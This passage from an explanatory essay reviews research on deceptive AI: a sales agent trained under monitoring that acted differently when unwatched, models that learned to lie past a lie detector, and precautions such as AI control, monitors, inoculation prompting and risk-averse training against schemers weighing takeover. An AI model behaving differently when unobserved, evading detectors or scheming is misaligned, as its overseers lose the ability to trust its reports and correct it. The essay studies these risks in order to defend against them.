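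The reward covered the quality of the work and obedience to the rule. Every training episode was monitored, so an AI that always obeyed and an AI that obeyed only when watched would have received the same reward. Across the three settings, the gap between how often the model obeyed with a monitor and without one grew from 1–18 percentage points before the reinforcement learning to 43–95 afterwards. After training, the sales agent recommended the paid plan when watched and the free plan when it wasn't. It was deceiving its employer for the customers' benefit, but an AI with a worse goal could use the same policy.

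This is good evidence for one step of the argument, that selection can't remove a motive it can't distinguish from obedience, and may even strengthen it. But the researchers had implanted the long-term goal, and a control model without it developed no such gap in two of the three settings. In the third it developed some gap, apparently from following the rule and not from reasoning about oversight. The researchers had also worded the requests partly to get as much scheming-like reasoning as possible before training. The result held fully for one other model, partly for a second and not at all for the Nemotron models. The behaviour also didn't extend to a separate test of self-preservation.

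Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came closer to the step in which developers train against what they notice. They built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, then scored an undetected lie at 2, a truthful reply at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie scores

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

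which is lower than the truth whenever d is above one third. Beyond that point, a model can gain by lying only if it finds lies that the detector is unusually likely to miss.

Some models learned to lie in ways the detector missed. When the training method let models try out their own replies, the share of deceptive replies could exceed 85%. The same method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough, or when training penalised them heavily enough for moving away from an honest starting model. A method that learned only from a fixed set of replies kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Developers therefore have some control over the odds, used in the earlier calculation, that retraining fixes a model instead of teaching it to hide.

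However, the models were small and already trained to be honest, and they lied about facts stated in their instructions. A model can tell such lies without any goal beyond a single reply. Neither experiment tested the ratchet's central claim, that a model becomes more patient through repeated rounds of inspection and retraining.

### Which precautions fit which kind

Checking an AI's output before anyone acts on it helps against both kinds of deception because it doesn't require knowing the AI's motive. Limiting what an AI can reach also helps against both. Redwood Research's approach to security, called AI control, assumes that an AI is trying as hard as it can to defeat its developers. A defence that works against such an AI should also work against one that is only trying to get a good score. Mallen warns that this approach won't improve sloppy work, and that it becomes unreliable at the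 levels of ability where short-sighted AIs could take over.

Better grading helps more against a score-seeker than against a schemer. It quickly changes what a score-seeker does and makes training less likely to reward cheating in the first place. A schemer keeps its goal and loses only some of its opportunities to pass off bad work. Developers also need to keep some of their best checks out of training, since a check can stop working once they train on it.

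Small tasks mainly protect against deception confined to a single task, because a schemer can pursue an ambitious plan through a hundred of them. Small tasks help against a schemer when they limit what it can access. If an assistant working on a company's login system can't see which other systems the company runs, it will find it harder to plant a fault that a later instance can use.

Honest tests, promises of a high score and monitors that are copies of the model all depend on the AI caring little about what happens later. Mallen adds that developers could also use this short-sightedness by training such a model to invent attacks that fool its monitor, then using those attacks to improve the monitor. The model would have every reason to do its best, whereas a schemer might avoid finding the attacks it hoped to use.

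Some precautions against one kind of deception could make the other more likely. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that cheating on the task is acceptable, so a model that cheats is still following instructions and doesn't learn to defy them. Mallen thinks this is a promising way to prevent fitness-seeking, but he worries that it could encourage scheming because it also makes the idea of playing along in training to protect one's values very prominent.

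Paying an AI not to rebel has so far looked like a remedy for AIs with modest goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes extending it by training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This training might change the choice of the schemer in the honest-test example, which preferred a 1% chance of a takeover worth 1,000 to a computing cluster worth 1. If it valued resources by their square root, the takeover would be worth about 32 and a 1% chance of it about 0.3, so it should take the cluster, which would still be worth 1. The proposal works only if the training succeeds even on an AI whose other goals have gone wrong, and if the AI believes that people will pay.

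Mallen's main suggestion for countering the ratchet itself is to use visible misbehaviour as evidence. This might persuade a company to slow down, or to pay for closer supervision of training and more auditing after release. He thinks it quite plausible that such spending, if used wisely, could produce models that are actually safe rather than better at hiding misbehaviour.
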